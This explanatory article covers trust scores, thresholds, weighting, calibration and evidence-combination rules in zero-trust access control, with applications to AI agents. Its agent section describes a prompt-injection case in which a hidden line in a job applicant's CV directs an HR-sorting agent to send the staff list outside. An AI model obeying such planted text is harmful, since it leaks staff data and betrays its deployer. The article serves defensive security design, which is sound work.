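# Trust scores and thresholds in security decisions, and their use for AI agents

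## What is the difference between a trusted/untrusted label and a trust score?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who or what may use a resource, for example to open a file, query a database or send a payment. In a simple version, an administrator labels each user, device or program as trusted or untrusted, and anything labelled trusted gets access. A trust score is a number that summarises the evidence for relying on a request, or on the party making it. To use the score, someone must also set a threshold, which is the minimum score a request needs for a given action on a given resource. A score of 0.7 might be high enough to read the staff calendar but too low to change a salary, whereas a label allows both actions or neither.

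The difference is less clear in real systems, which often turn a score into a yes-or-no decision and may use a lot of history in a yes-or-no rule.

### The perimeter model and zero trust

Traditionally, the label depended on network location. Under this perimeter model, an organisation put firewalls between its internal network and the internet, checked people as they came in, and then gave them access to a broad collection of resources. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the main guidance on zero trust from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the model to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everyone beyond it counts as trusted. It calls the area beyond the checkpoint an implicit trust zone. The checkpoint cannot apply any further policy to traffic inside the zone, because that traffic has already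 passed through it.

An attacker who gets through the perimeter can therefore move fairly freely from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. Security people call this lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. Staff also began to connect from home, bring their own devices and use cloud services on other companies' hardware, and a firewall around the office protected none of that. Borchert told Breaking Defense, in *Delving deeper into zero trust with NIST scientists* (2021), that incidents such as the breach that came to light in March 2014 at the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, convinced him that the move away from the perimeter was inevitable.

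The US Defense Department had already published a strategy called "black core", which shifted attention from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against relying on one static defence around a large network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust" for this approach.

Zero trust is a security approach in which an organisation does not trust a user, device or program just because of its network location or owner, and evaluates each request for a resource. The name is a little misleading because the system does extend trust, though not by default, and passing the check for one resource does not give access to another. It is like moving an airport's checkpoint from the terminal entrance to each individual door, so that each check gives access to a smaller area.

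Most organisations run a mixture of the two models. In the United States, even federal planning for zero trust is incomplete. *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that by August 2026 only 5 of 22 civilian agencies had addressed the selected federal guidance in their zero-trust plans. The count covers only plans, so it doesn't show how much each agency still relies on its perimeter.

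### One request, step by step

In a zero-trust system, a policy engine makes access decisions, and an enforcement point in front of the resource carries them out. A policy administrator between the two opens and closes connections based on the engine's decisions. NIST calls the engine and administrator together the "policy decision point", and some products combine them into one service.

Suppose an employee with a company laptop wants to open the human resources database. In one common arrangement that Rose and colleagues describe, the enforcement point consists of a small program on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The program forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.

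The engine then runs what NIST calls a trust algorithm, the procedure that turns evidence into a decision. Its inputs fall into five groups:

- the request itself, including the resource, the application and the version of the operating system;
- records about the requester, such as privileges and the results of login checks, and in some designs past behaviour;
- the known state of the laptop, for comparison with the state it shows now;
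- the minimum requirements of the resource, for example a login with more than one factor, or no connections from overseas;
- intelligence about current attacks and malware.

The engine logs its decision. The administrator sets up a data channel between the laptop and the gateway only if the engine approves, using a session key or something similar. The connection ends when the work is done, but the administrator can cut it sooner, for example if the employee is asked to log in again and fails.

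### Criteria or a score, with or without history

Labels and scores differ in how the trust algorithm evaluates evidence. Rose and colleagues distinguish criteria-based algorithms from score-based ones. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list. A score-based algorithm multiplies a value for each source of evidence by a weight set by the organisation, combines the results into a confidence level, and compares that level with the threshold for the resource.

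Some invented numbers show how the two can disagree. Let the employee log in with two factors, from the office, on a laptop that lacks one recent update. A criteria-based algorithm that demands a fully updated laptop refuses. Now let a score-based algorithm give the login a weight of 0.5, the laptop 0.3 and the location 0.2, and let the missing update lower the laptop's value from 1 to 0.6:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.88

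The employee's score is high enough to read the database, which has a threshold of 0.8, but too low to edit salaries, which has a threshold of 0.9. The strong login compensates for the weak laptop, and this compensation makes a score both appealing and dangerous. If the laptop has malware and its value drops to 0, the total is still 0.70, which is too low for the database but high enough for any resource with a threshold of 0.6.

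Rose and colleagues also distinguish a singular algorithm, which evaluates each request alone, from a contextual one, which takes the requester's recent history into account. In their example, an employee in human resources who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records in a working day suddenly opens more than 100. A singular algorithm treats the hundredth request the same as the first, because both come from the same valid account and laptop, with the same permission to read personnel records. A contextual algorithm can detect the unusual number of requests because it uses the record of earlier ones.

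In this example, a thief with the employee's credentials and laptop can still reach the employee database, because the account is authorized to use it. Zero trust stops the thief from getting into the payment system, but it does much less to protect the records that the stolen account can legitimately open, unless the system detects the pattern of activity.

The contextual algorithm in the example sends an alert but does not block anything, so if nobody reads the alert until morning, the records may be gone. A patient thief can take 25 records a day, or 2,500 in a hundred working days, without leaving the normal range. Rose and colleagues suggest that contextual algorithms can also help against attackers who stay close to normal behaviour. To do that, the system needs evidence besides the daily count, and they give one example, requests outside business hours. In a companion case, an accountant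 tries to reach the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar location, and the system requires stronger proof of identity.

A contextual algorithm uses history, so the policy engine must keep information on every user and program, and the enforcement points must report behaviour back to it. A singular algorithm, which doesn't use that history, can be faster. A contextual algorithm will also annoy people if it makes them log in again for behaviour that is normal in their job. Rose and colleagues still consider a contextual algorithm ideal where the infrastructure allows it, and they consider one that also uses a score the most flexible.

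The choice between a score and a list of criteria is separate from the choice between singular and contextual evaluation. An organisation can use a score-based, singular system, which scores each request and immediately discards the result. It can also use a criteria-based, contextual system, which checks a fixed list of conditions, including how many records the employee has opened today.

### What can be binary and what can be graded

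At least three parts of an access decision can each be binary or graded, independently of the others. Much of the confusion about labels and scores comes from calling a whole system "binary".

| Part of the decision | Binary form | Graded form |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The laptop has the latest update or lacks it | The account has opened 27 records today, or 104 |
| Judgement of the requester | Every condition holds, or at least one fails | A score of 0.88 |
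| Response | Open the resource or refuse | Allow reading without writing, or ask for a new login |

A trusted/untrusted label is a binary judgement and usually leads to a binary response. A trust score is a graded judgement, but the response to it can be either graded or binary. In the design described in *Agentic-ZTA* (2026), for example, several AI agents each assess an access request and give a score and a stated confidence. A fixed procedure merges the assessments, giving less weight to those with low confidence, so that the outcome does not rest on a language model's judgement alone. The final output is either ALLOW or DENY. The design also includes a veto, so a refusal by any agent it treats as core denies the request whatever the merged result.

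A rule can also use detailed evidence without computing a score for the requester. For example, a rule might admit an employee who has opened fewer than 100 records today, is working at a usual hour, is connecting from a familiar country and is using a laptop with no security alert in the past week. Each condition draws on history, so the rule uses richer evidence than many scores do. Yes-or-no conditions can even produce graded access, because an organisation can write one list of conditions for reading a file and a longer list for changing it. A requester who meets only the shorter list can read the file but not change it.

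NIST's zero trust guidance, by Rose and colleagues, explicitly provides for scores and lists previously observed behaviour among the things a policy may consider. When a score falls short of the threshold, the system may refuse the request or reduce privileges, for example by letting the requester read a file but not write to it. The policy administrator can also put a session on hold until the user logs in again. The common claim that zero trust makes only binary decisions is therefore wrong as an account of NIST's guidance. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) makes this claim when it describes zero trust as verifying identity and checking permission, "binary decisions at each request", and contrasts it with a graduated assessment of behaviour over time.

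Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* describes "traditional security frameworks" similarly, and adds that they establish trust once and maintain it afterwards. That fits the perimeter model well enough, but not zero trust, whose central requirement is to keep re-evaluating trust.

The mistake is understandable, though, because NIST's policy engine logs each decision as approved or denied, and any single action either happens or doesn't. The guidance permits scores but gives no formula for computing one and no recommended threshold, so an organisation that wants a score has to find a method elsewhere. According to the guidance, the weights may belong to a vendor's proprietary algorithm. The second criticism in the paper on cross-vendor trust is that zero-trust frameworks give one vendor no way to see how far another has come to trust a tool. NIST's passage on scores doesn't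 address this.

### AI agents and the valid login

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some independence from its user. Organisations have long given accounts to software, such as the service account that copies a database every night. In *Why 'never trust, always verify'*, a TechRadar opinion piece, an executive of the security company Cato Networks writes that a service account follows code written in advance, whereas an agent interprets a goal, picks its tools and works out how to proceed. The nightly copy's code and list of permissions describe fairly well what it will do, but an agent's permissions show only which actions it could take.

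An attacker can exploit that gap through prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, an agent that sorts job applications might have access to the human resources database. An applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the agent to send the staff list to an outside address. If the agent obeys, nobody has stolen a password, and the agent is still the one the organisation deployed, running on the right machine with genuine credentials.

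So a valid login establishes identity but gives almost no information about conduct. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on agents in high-performance computing, makes this point about zero trust, noting that a legitimate, correctly authenticated agent may still leave its authorised task after hostile input hijacks it. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, adds that an agent typically authenticates once and then acts for the rest of the session on credentials that stay valid, without producing any signal designed to trigger another check. Kovalsky works for Netskope, another security company, and both companies have an interest in the view that danger begins after login. But the argument doesn't depend on them, since Rose and colleagues warned in 2020, before the current generation of agents, that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on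 the attacker's behalf.

Replacing the label with a score does not solve this by itself. In the earlier example with invented weights, the score depends on login, machine and location. The hidden line in the poisoned CV changes none of these, so the agent's score is the same before and after it reads the file, and any threshold would give the same result both times. The score can change only if it uses evidence about what the agent is doing, which is a reason to use a contextual algorithm and to check much more often than once per session. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes making a trust decision on each step an agent takes, and presents this as the next stage of an older trend. BeyondCorp, Google's internal access system, moved the trust decision to the individual request, and zero trust extended that across the enterprise.

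The records example also needs some adjustment for agents. An agent checking every contract before a pay round might legitimately open thousands of records in a few minutes, and a limit suited to a human employee would stop it. What counts as unusual depends on the task, so a policy engine with no information about the task can't reliably identify unusual activity.

### NIST's guidance since 2020

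NIST has supplemented this guidance but not revised it. Its status page for the document by Rose and colleagues lists the August 2020 edition, and the only planning note there, from April 2024, concerns unofficial translations. NIST's suggested citation still gave the 2020 edition on 2 December 2026. The distinctions between criteria and scores, and between singular and contextual algorithms, therefore stand as first published. Other agencies continue to build on the document. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Publishes New Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines*, it is one of the frameworks behind the National Security Agency's recent instructions for reaching zero trust in phases.

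One supplement, Special Publication 800-207A, extends the approach to cloud-native applications, where much of the traffic is between programs and a program's identity matters as much as a user's. NIST worked with 24 collaborators on *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practice guide with example systems. The guide is voluntary, like the rest of the series.

In February 2026, the NCCoE, a NIST centre, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which it asked, among other questions, how AI agents differ from other software agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the concept paper names the 2020 guidance as a possible reference point. The concept paper received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, Booth and colleagues (2026) published ten principles in *Design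 Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles call for giving each agent its own identity and minimal, temporary, revocable access, and for keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. Access decisions should also be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same result. Both a fixed list of conditions and a weighted sum with a threshold meet this requirement, but it counts against letting a language model make the decision without fixed rules. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten principles, and it plans to publish a practice guide as the project's final product.

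## Where do the weights in a trust score come from?

The weights in the human resources example (0.5 for the login, 0.3 for the laptop and 0.2 for the location) were invented. A real policy engine needs weights that someone can justify. An organisation can ask experts for weights, learn them from past requests labelled as legitimate or not, or calculate them from how often a signal appears in each group of requests. For any of these methods, it first has to turn observations, such as a login at 3 a.m., into numbers.

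### From an observation to a number

*Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues, Ulm University, 2023) lists 29 "trust attributes" collected from the research literature, properties that can raise trust in a request. Ten describe the user, including passwords and other login factors, usual working hours, typing behaviour and the rate of requests. Sixteen describe the device, including its updates, its location and the result of its last antivirus scan. The other three describe how the communication channel authenticates the two ends, keeps the data confidential and protects it from tampering. The list covers user, device and channel because any one of them can do damage alone, as when an honest employee uses an infected laptop.

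For each attribute, the method needs a list of values that increase trust, called target values, and a function that assigns a weight to each. When a request arrives, the policy engine looks up the attribute's actual value. If that value is on the list, the engine adds its weight to the score, and otherwise it adds nothing. The function can also give points for partial matches. For an employee who usually logs in at 9 a.m., it might give 3 points for a login at 9 a.m., 2 points at 11 a.m. and none at 3 a.m.

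In the paper's example, an employee called Alice wants to open her company's code repository. Her correct password earns 5 points. The repository's server runs outdated system software, which makes access riskier, so the threshold is 10. The engine refuses because her score has to exceed the threshold. The example counts only one attribute for the score and one for the threshold. Alice might earn enough points if the engine also counted a familiar laptop and a usual hour.

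Under this additive rule, evidence against a request doesn't lower its score. A login at an unusual hour adds 0, and so does a login by a new employee whose usual hours nobody has recorded yet. The sum therefore doesn't show whether evidence counted against the request or was missing. A second algorithm in the same paper, based on subjective logic, does separate the two cases.

Bradatsch and colleagues also tested whether scoring slows access down. They ran the system on four connected servers and sent it requests from up to 128 parallel processes. With 64 processes and all attributes coming from the database, the additive algorithm took a median of 296 milliseconds to reach a decision with a fixed threshold, and 317 milliseconds, about 7% longer, when the engine recalculated the threshold for every request. When the attributes were already cached, the times fell to 126 and 133 milliseconds.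 The calculation itself took 10 to 40 millionths of a second, so almost all the delay came from fetching evidence and sending messages.

The attributes in this test had dummy values and weights. This hardly affects the speed results, but it leaves no right answers to compare the decisions with, so the test cannot measure correctness. The authors leave accuracy, meaning low rates of both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, to future work.

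### Weights from expert judgement

The weight function includes a value for a password but provides no basis for setting it at 5 rather than 3. Bradatsch and colleagues say security experts should set the values for each enterprise. They found that several earlier academic papers used fixed weights without defining them further.

Expert judgement has real advantages. It is available on the first day, before the system has any history, and it can cover an attack that has never happened to the organisation. An expert can also give extra weight to signals that are hard to fake. But two competent experts can disagree, and their disagreement can change decisions. Suppose a second expert swaps the weights in the human resources example, giving the laptop 0.5 and the login 0.3. The employee whose laptop lacks an update now scores

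0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80

instead of 0.88, which only just reaches the database's threshold of 0.8. With malware on the laptop, the score drops to 0.50 instead of 0.70, and the request no longer reaches a threshold of 0.6. Nothing about the employee or the laptop has changed. Without a record of how past requests turned out, neither expert can show that the other is wrong.

Weighting every input equally is still a judgement about how much each one should count. In *TrustZero* (2025), a zero-trust design, the score is the number of valid signatures that servers have put on a user's public key, so every signature is worth one point. This is meant to make fake identities slow to build, because an attacker needs time to collect signatures from many different servers. The arithmetic is easy to understand, but it treats a signature from a carelessly run server as being worth as much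 as one from a careful server.

### Likelihood ratios as weights

A likelihood ratio offers a more principled answer. It measures how much more often a signal appears in legitimate requests than in illegitimate ones. Let L stand for a legitimate request, A for an attack and x for the signal. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

P(L given x) = P(x given L) × P(L) / P(x)

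P(A given x) = P(x given A) × P(A) / P(x)

Dividing one by the other removes P(x) and leaves a statement about odds:

odds of legitimacy after the signal = odds before × P(x given L) / P(x given A)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. With several independent signals, the ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds after = log odds before + log ratio of signal 1 + log ratio of signal 2 + …

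This is an additive score like the one from Ulm, but each signal's weight is the logarithm of a measurable ratio, so bad evidence now lowers the score. In base 2, a weight of +1 doubles the odds that a request is legitimate, −1 halves them, and 0 leaves them unchanged.

Login data from LinkedIn show how this works. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) compared legitimate logins with two kinds of attack, one by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and one on accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. The paper reports the percentage of logins in each group that came from a country already in the account's history. Those percentages appear below. The new-country column is the remainder, and the weights are calculated from the percentages.

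| Logins | Familiar country | New country | Weight of a familiar country | Weight of a new country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 96.3% | 3.7% | – | – |
| Botnet | 1.0% | 99.0% | +6.6 | −4.7 |
| Compromised accounts | 93.3% | 6.7% | +0.05 | −0.9 |

Against the botnet, the ratio for a new country is 3.7 / 99.0, or about 0.037, and its base-2 logarithm is −4.7. Suppose that one login in 1,000 comes from this botnet and the rest are legitimate. The odds of legitimacy start at 999 to 1, which has a base-2 logarithm of about 10.0. A login from a new country brings the total down to 5.2, or odds of about 37 to 1, so the login is still 97% likely to be legitimate. The counts give the same odds, since in a million logins about 37,000 legitimate ones and 990 attacks come from a new country.

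If the login also comes from a browser that the account has never used, and this happens in 10% of legitimate logins and 80% of attacks, the ratio is 1/8 and the weight is −3. The total falls to 2.2, a probability of about 82% that the login is legitimate. Adding the weights assumes that a new country doesn't make a new browser more likely, either among legitimate logins or among attacks. This assumption would fail if, for example, people often bought a new phone when they travelled.

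In the table, the same signal has a weight of +6.6 against one kind of attacker and almost zero against another. The attackers who compromised accounts had already got past LinkedIn's defences, which included a country check, so most of them looked local. A weight therefore depends on both the signal and the particular population of attackers. If the attackers change their methods, the weight is out of date even if legitimate users behave as before.

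### Learning weights from labelled logins

A service without many confirmed attacks can't count how often attackers show a given signal. Freeman and colleagues found a way around this. They assumed that an attacker who doesn't know the victim will show values roughly in proportion to their frequency across the whole site, adjusted by reputation scores that mark some internet addresses as suspicious. Suppose one internet provider accounts for half of a member's past logins but only 0.1% of the site's. Before any adjustment for reputation, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, and the weight is about +9. (Freeman and colleagues put attacks on top of the fraction, so a high score in their paper means suspicion.)

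The method needs an allowance for values it has never seen, since an observed frequency of zero makes the ratio undefined. After nine logins from nine different addresses, with an allowance for three unseen ones, a new address gets a probability of 1/12 instead of zero. Although the method is driven by data, its results can depend heavily on the size of this allowance, which rests partly on an expert's sense of what is plausible. In a small illustration of the initial setting, a login from a new country was still half as probable as one from the most common provider in the most common country. Freeman and colleagues felt from experience that the gap should be much wider, and partly for that reason they increased the allowance. The share of attacks caught by one version of the model rose from 43% to 88%.

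The formula treats every feature equally. With labelled attacks, a service can instead use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separate attacks from legitimate logins. Freeman and colleagues tested this with two features, the internet address and the browser's description of itself. With the threshold set so that 10% of legitimate logins would face an extra check, equal weights caught 75% of the attacks and learned weights caught 89%. The learned weights did better against the botnet (95%) than against the compromised accounts (77%).

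Such weights may carry over from one service to another, at least for password logins. In *Pump Up Password Security!*, Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a login service with 3.3 million users at the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. Within the address feature, they calculated a weight of 0.6 for the full internet address, 0.3 for the network it belongs to and 0.1 for the country. These weights were very similar to those from a service with only 780 users, and swapping one set for the other barely changed the results. Copying the rest of the set-up may still be unsafe. In their study of the smaller service, *What's in Score for Website Users*, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021) warned that even small changes to the configuration can greatly affect both security and convenience.

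### Too few attacks to learn from

Telenor's data contained 12.5 million successful logins, of which its security team had identified 87 as account takeovers, or about one in 144,000. A model can learn legitimate behaviour in great detail from such data, but it has only 87 examples of takeovers. The small number of takeovers also makes success hard to measure. At one setting, the system caught 68 of the 87, or 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 86%.

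The labels are also incomplete. A takeover that nobody noticed is recorded as a legitimate login. LinkedIn's existing defences also blocked many login attempts, and Freeman and colleagues had no reliable way to tell which of those were real takeovers. They had reason to think that takeovers were a fairly small part of the blocked traffic, so they couldn't label every blocked login as an attack.

Failed logins are far more plentiful, but learning from them made detection worse when Wiefling and colleagues tried it at Telenor, where 18.8 million attempts had failed. They raised the risk score of addresses and browsers that appeared often in failed attempts. For every kind of attacker they tested, legitimate users then had to prove their identity more often for the same level of protection. They think this probably happened because attackers choose popular browsers, which made ordinary users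 of those browsers look suspicious. They recommend against using attack data in this way.

Crude attacks also outnumber careful ones. At Telenor, 97% of the identified attacks came from a country other than the victim's. Weights learned from all of these attacks would mostly reflect the ones that a simple country check can already stop. An organisation that has just deployed its first AI agent has no history of attacks on that agent, so its first weights will have to come largely from judgement.

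### When 0.8 means 80%

*Zero Trust for Cyber Resilience* (2023) defines a trust score as the probability that an entity is not adversarial to the system. This is a much stronger claim than that a higher score is better, because it requires the scores to be calibrated. About 80% of requests scored 0.8, for example, should turn out to be legitimate.

To test this, an organisation groups past requests by score and compares each group's score with the share of its requests that proved legitimate. Here is an invented result for 10,000 requests.

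| Score | Requests | Legitimate | Share legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 8,991 | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The score puts the groups in the right order, so a threshold can still separate safer requests from riskier ones. As a probability, though, it is badly off. Read literally, 0.8 means that one request in five is an attack, when the real figure is one in a hundred. A common summary is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of requests:

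0.90 × 0.099 + 0.08 × 0.19 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.11

A perfectly calibrated score would have a gap of zero. The organisation can repair this one without changing the ranking by replacing 0.9 with 0.999, 0.8 with 0.99 and 0.5 with 0.9, and then checking the new values on requests it didn't use for the repair.

There is no reason to expect a score built from hand-set weights to be calibrated. If the Ulm system doubled every weight and the threshold, Alice would score 10 against a threshold of 20 and every decision would stay the same, whereas doubling a probability would change its meaning. Dividing the total by its maximum puts it between 0 and 1 but does not turn it into a frequency. Ulm's subjective-logic algorithm outputs what Bradatsch and colleagues describe as the probability that the user is trustworthy. In their example, it is 0.3 for someone who enters the right password after five failures.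 The inputs to that example are illustrative, so the 0.3 would also need to be compared with real outcomes.

Learned weights can fail the test as well. Researchers often train on a sample in which attacks are much more common than in real traffic, because otherwise it would contain very few. Suppose attacks make up 1 in 100 of the training data but 1 in 100,000 live requests. A trust score of 0.8 in training means odds of 4 to 1 that the request is legitimate. In live traffic those odds are about 1,000 times higher, so the correct probability is about 0.9998. Freeman and colleagues also used far fewer legitimate logins than LinkedIn had, and they judged their model by measures that don't depend on the proportion of attacks. Those measures show how well the score ranks logins but provide no evidence about calibration.

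Papers use the word "calibrated" in different ways. Wiefling and colleagues say they calibrated their risk scores, by which they mean that they chose thresholds that would block a given share of attackers, such as 99%. This is useful, but it doesn't make the score a probability.

The rarity of attacks also limits calibration tests, especially near the top of the scale, where most requests score. If 30,000 requests with the same score include no known attack, the true attack rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. An organisation can check fairly easily whether 0.8 means 80%, but it needs a lot of traffic and good labels to distinguish 0.9999 from 0.99999.

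### What current research uses

*Trust Quantification on Zero Trust Architecture* (Nam, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 50 studies that compute trust scores for zero-trust systems. Half of them use a weighted sum, which the survey attributes to its simplicity, speed and ease of interpretation. Most of the others use Bayesian models, machine-learning models or fuzzy logic, which works with graded categories such as "fairly trusted". Between 2020 and 2024, many studies relied on fuzzy rules defined by experts. Models that learn from data have become more common since 2025. Part of this apparent shift may come from how the survey selected papers, because it required a minimum number of citations for older papers but not for recent ones.

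The weights in a weighted sum can come from experts or from data, so the 50% figure doesn't show where the weights came from. A more worrying figure in the survey is that 68% of the studies built their own simulations for training and testing. Nam and colleagues explain that public datasets usually lack the mix of user, device and context information that zero trust needs. But researchers who build a simulation also decide how the attackers behave. If they assume that attackers log in from new countries, a learning method will give the country a large weight, and that weight will do well in a test built on the same assumption. The accounts compromised at LinkedIn, where 93.3% of logins came from a familiar country, would be a much harder test.

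Few of the surveyed models have a way to correct their weights later. Nam and colleagues scored each study from 0 to 2 on whether its model has a mechanism for improving as new data arrive. The average was 0.6, the lowest of the five marks they gave the models. A single reviewer assigned all the marks, so small differences between them mean little, but the other four averages ranged from 1.1 to 1.9.

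## How should different kinds of evidence be combined?

Suppose the agent that sorts job applications asks to open the staff list in the human resources database. The policy engine has four scores for the request, each between 0 and 1. The agent gets 0.98 for identity, because its credentials are valid, 0.95 for attestation, the cryptographic proof of which software is running and in what environment, and 0.90 for past behaviour. The source of the text it has just read gets 0.20, because that text is a CV from a stranger. These scores and the threshold of 0.70 are invented.

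| Rule | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.20) / 4 | 0.76 | Allow |
| Product | 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 | 0.17 | Refuse |
| Minimum | The lowest of the four | 0.20 | Refuse |

The evidence and the threshold are the same in every row, so the choice of rule decides whether the agent gets the staff list.

### What the mean, the product and the minimum assume

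The right rule for combining evidence depends on how the parts of the situation work together. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch, in *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion* (2013), compare a chain with a relay swimming team. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, whereas the average strength of the swimmers is a reasonable measure of the team's strength. Averaging the strength of a chain's links might give a satisfactory answer in some cases, but it could be fatal if someone's life depended on the chain.

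The mean lets a strong score make up for a weak one. In the example, if the source score fell from 0.20 to 0, the mean would still be 0.71, and the request would be allowed however suspicious the text was. To block the request at a source score of 0.20, that score would need about 33% of the total weight instead of 25%. Half the studies that Nam and colleagues surveyed use weighted sums, which allow the same kind of compensation.

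The product assumes that each score is the probability that one part of the request is in order, that every part has to be in order, and that the parts fail independently. Independence doesn't matter much for this request. However the four parts are related, the probability that all of them are in order is at least 0.98 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.20 − 3 = 0.03 and at most 0.20, the lowest score, so it is far below 0.70.

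Whether 0.20 is a probability at all matters much more. Most CVs from strangers are harmless. If 0.20 just means "unverified sender", it doesn't imply that four in five such CVs will hijack the agent, and the product of 0.17 has no clear meaning. The product also falls as an organisation adds checks. Seven checks that each score 0.95 multiply to just under 0.70, so a request with seven good scores would fail. Using the geometric mean, which for four scores is the fourth root of their product, removes this effect. The agent's geometric mean is 0.64, so the request would still be refused.

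Taking the minimum means using only the worst score, so high scores on other checks cannot make up for a low one. This method needs no assumption about whether the scores are independent, but it is sensitive to errors. Suppose an engine runs ten checks, and each one wrongly gives a low score to 2% of legitimate requests. If the errors are independent, about 18% of legitimate requests will have at least one low score, and an engine that uses the minimum will refuse them all.

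A test on ordinary traffic may not show which rule is better. If the agent had read a document from a colleague and the source score were 0.92, the mean would be 0.94, the product 0.77 and the minimum 0.90, and all three would allow the request. Jøsang and colleagues describe an analyst who wrongly multiplies to count the apples in two baskets, and gets the right answer by coincidence when each basket holds two. An organisation therefore needs test cases in which one score is low and the rest are high, because the rules disagree in those cases.

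### Updating the odds

Likelihood ratios, which can serve as weights, also provide a rule for combining evidence, since each signal's ratio adjusts the odds that a session is sound. Suppose attackers hijack one session in 100, so those odds start at 99 to 1. A scanner then flags the CV because one sentence looks like an instruction, and this flag is 50 times likelier in a hijacked session:

odds after the flag = 99 / 50 = 1.98

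probability that the session is sound = 1.98 / 2.98 = 0.66

Counting sessions gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 sessions, 100 are hijacked and 9,900 are sound. If the scanner flags half of the hijacked sessions and 1% of the sound ones, it flags 50 hijacked sessions and 99 sound ones, so 66% of the flagged sessions are sound. With a threshold of 0.70, the system refuses the request even though most flagged sessions are sound.

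The Bayesian rule treats the agent's good scores differently than the mean does. In the mean, identity and attestation contribute 1.93 of the 3.03 total. But a poisoned CV doesn't change the agent's credentials or software, so valid results on both checks are about equally common in hijacked and sound sessions. Their likelihood ratio for this threat is therefore close to 1, and they barely change the odds. If the threat were a thief using the agent's password on another machine, the same attestation result would be strong evidence that the session was sound. Good scores can still compensate for bad ones under the Bayesian rule, but only if they help to distinguish a sound session from the attack in question.

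The rule needs numbers that an organisation may not have. If attackers hijack one session in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the same flag leaves a 0.95 probability that the session has not been hijacked, and the engine allows the request. For a newly deployed agent, both the starting odds and the factor of 50 would be estimates, so the figure of 0.66 is less precise than it looks.

### Evidence counted twice

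Multiplying likelihood ratios is only valid if the signals are independent both among sound sessions and among hijacked ones. Suppose the organisation adds a second scanner whose flag is also 50 times more likely in a hijacked session than in a sound one. If both scanners flag the CV, multiplying gives odds of 99 / 2,500 that the session is sound, or a probability of about 4%. But if the second scanner looks for the same phrases as the first and always gives the same result, its flag adds no information, and the probability is still 66%.

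Most real signals are somewhere in between. For the second signal, the engine needs a ratio that takes the first one into account:

P(second flag given first flag and hijacked) / P(second flag given first flag and sound)

If the second scanner also flags 90% of the hijacked sessions and 60% of the sound ones that the first scanner flagged, this ratio is 1.5 instead of 50. The odds become 99 / 75 = 1.32, a probability of 57%. An organisation can estimate this ratio from past sessions if enough of them have both results recorded. Otherwise, it is safer to treat closely related signals as one group with a single weight.

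Double counting can also make a dangerous request look safe. An identity check and a second check that relies on the same credential will both pass if someone steals it. Adding a second identity score of 0.98 to the agent's four scores raises the mean from 0.76 to 0.80, and adding a third raises it to 0.83, without any new evidence. The minimum stays at 0.20 however many copies are added.

Jøsang and colleagues use a jury to illustrate dependent evidence. Every juror has heard the same court proceedings, so adding jurors doesn't add evidence and shouldn't increase certainty about the verdict. By contrast, a mobile network operator that keeps recording a subscriber's location collects new evidence each time. They also describe a useful property to check, idempotence, which means that combining a piece of evidence with an exact copy of itself changes nothing. Rules for dependent evidence need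 this property. Two independent observations that agree are stronger evidence than one, so rules for independent evidence don't have it.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A score of 0.5 can be well founded or little more than a guess. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013), a draft book on reasoning with uncertain probabilities, contrasts the toss of a fair coin with the question of whether there is life on a planet in a particular solar system. Someone might put both probabilities at 0.5, but would have good grounds only for the coin.

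Subjective logic keeps these cases apart by replacing the single number with an "opinion" made up of four numbers:

- belief, b, is the share of support for the statement being true;
- disbelief, d, is the share of support for its being false;
- uncertainty, u, is the share left over for lack of evidence;
- the base rate, a, is the probability to assume when there is no evidence.

The first three add up to 1. To get an ordinary probability, the engine divides the uncertainty according to the base rate:

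probability = b + a × u

In one of Jøsang's examples, belief is 0.2, disbelief 0.5, uncertainty 0.3 and the base rate 0.6. The probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38.

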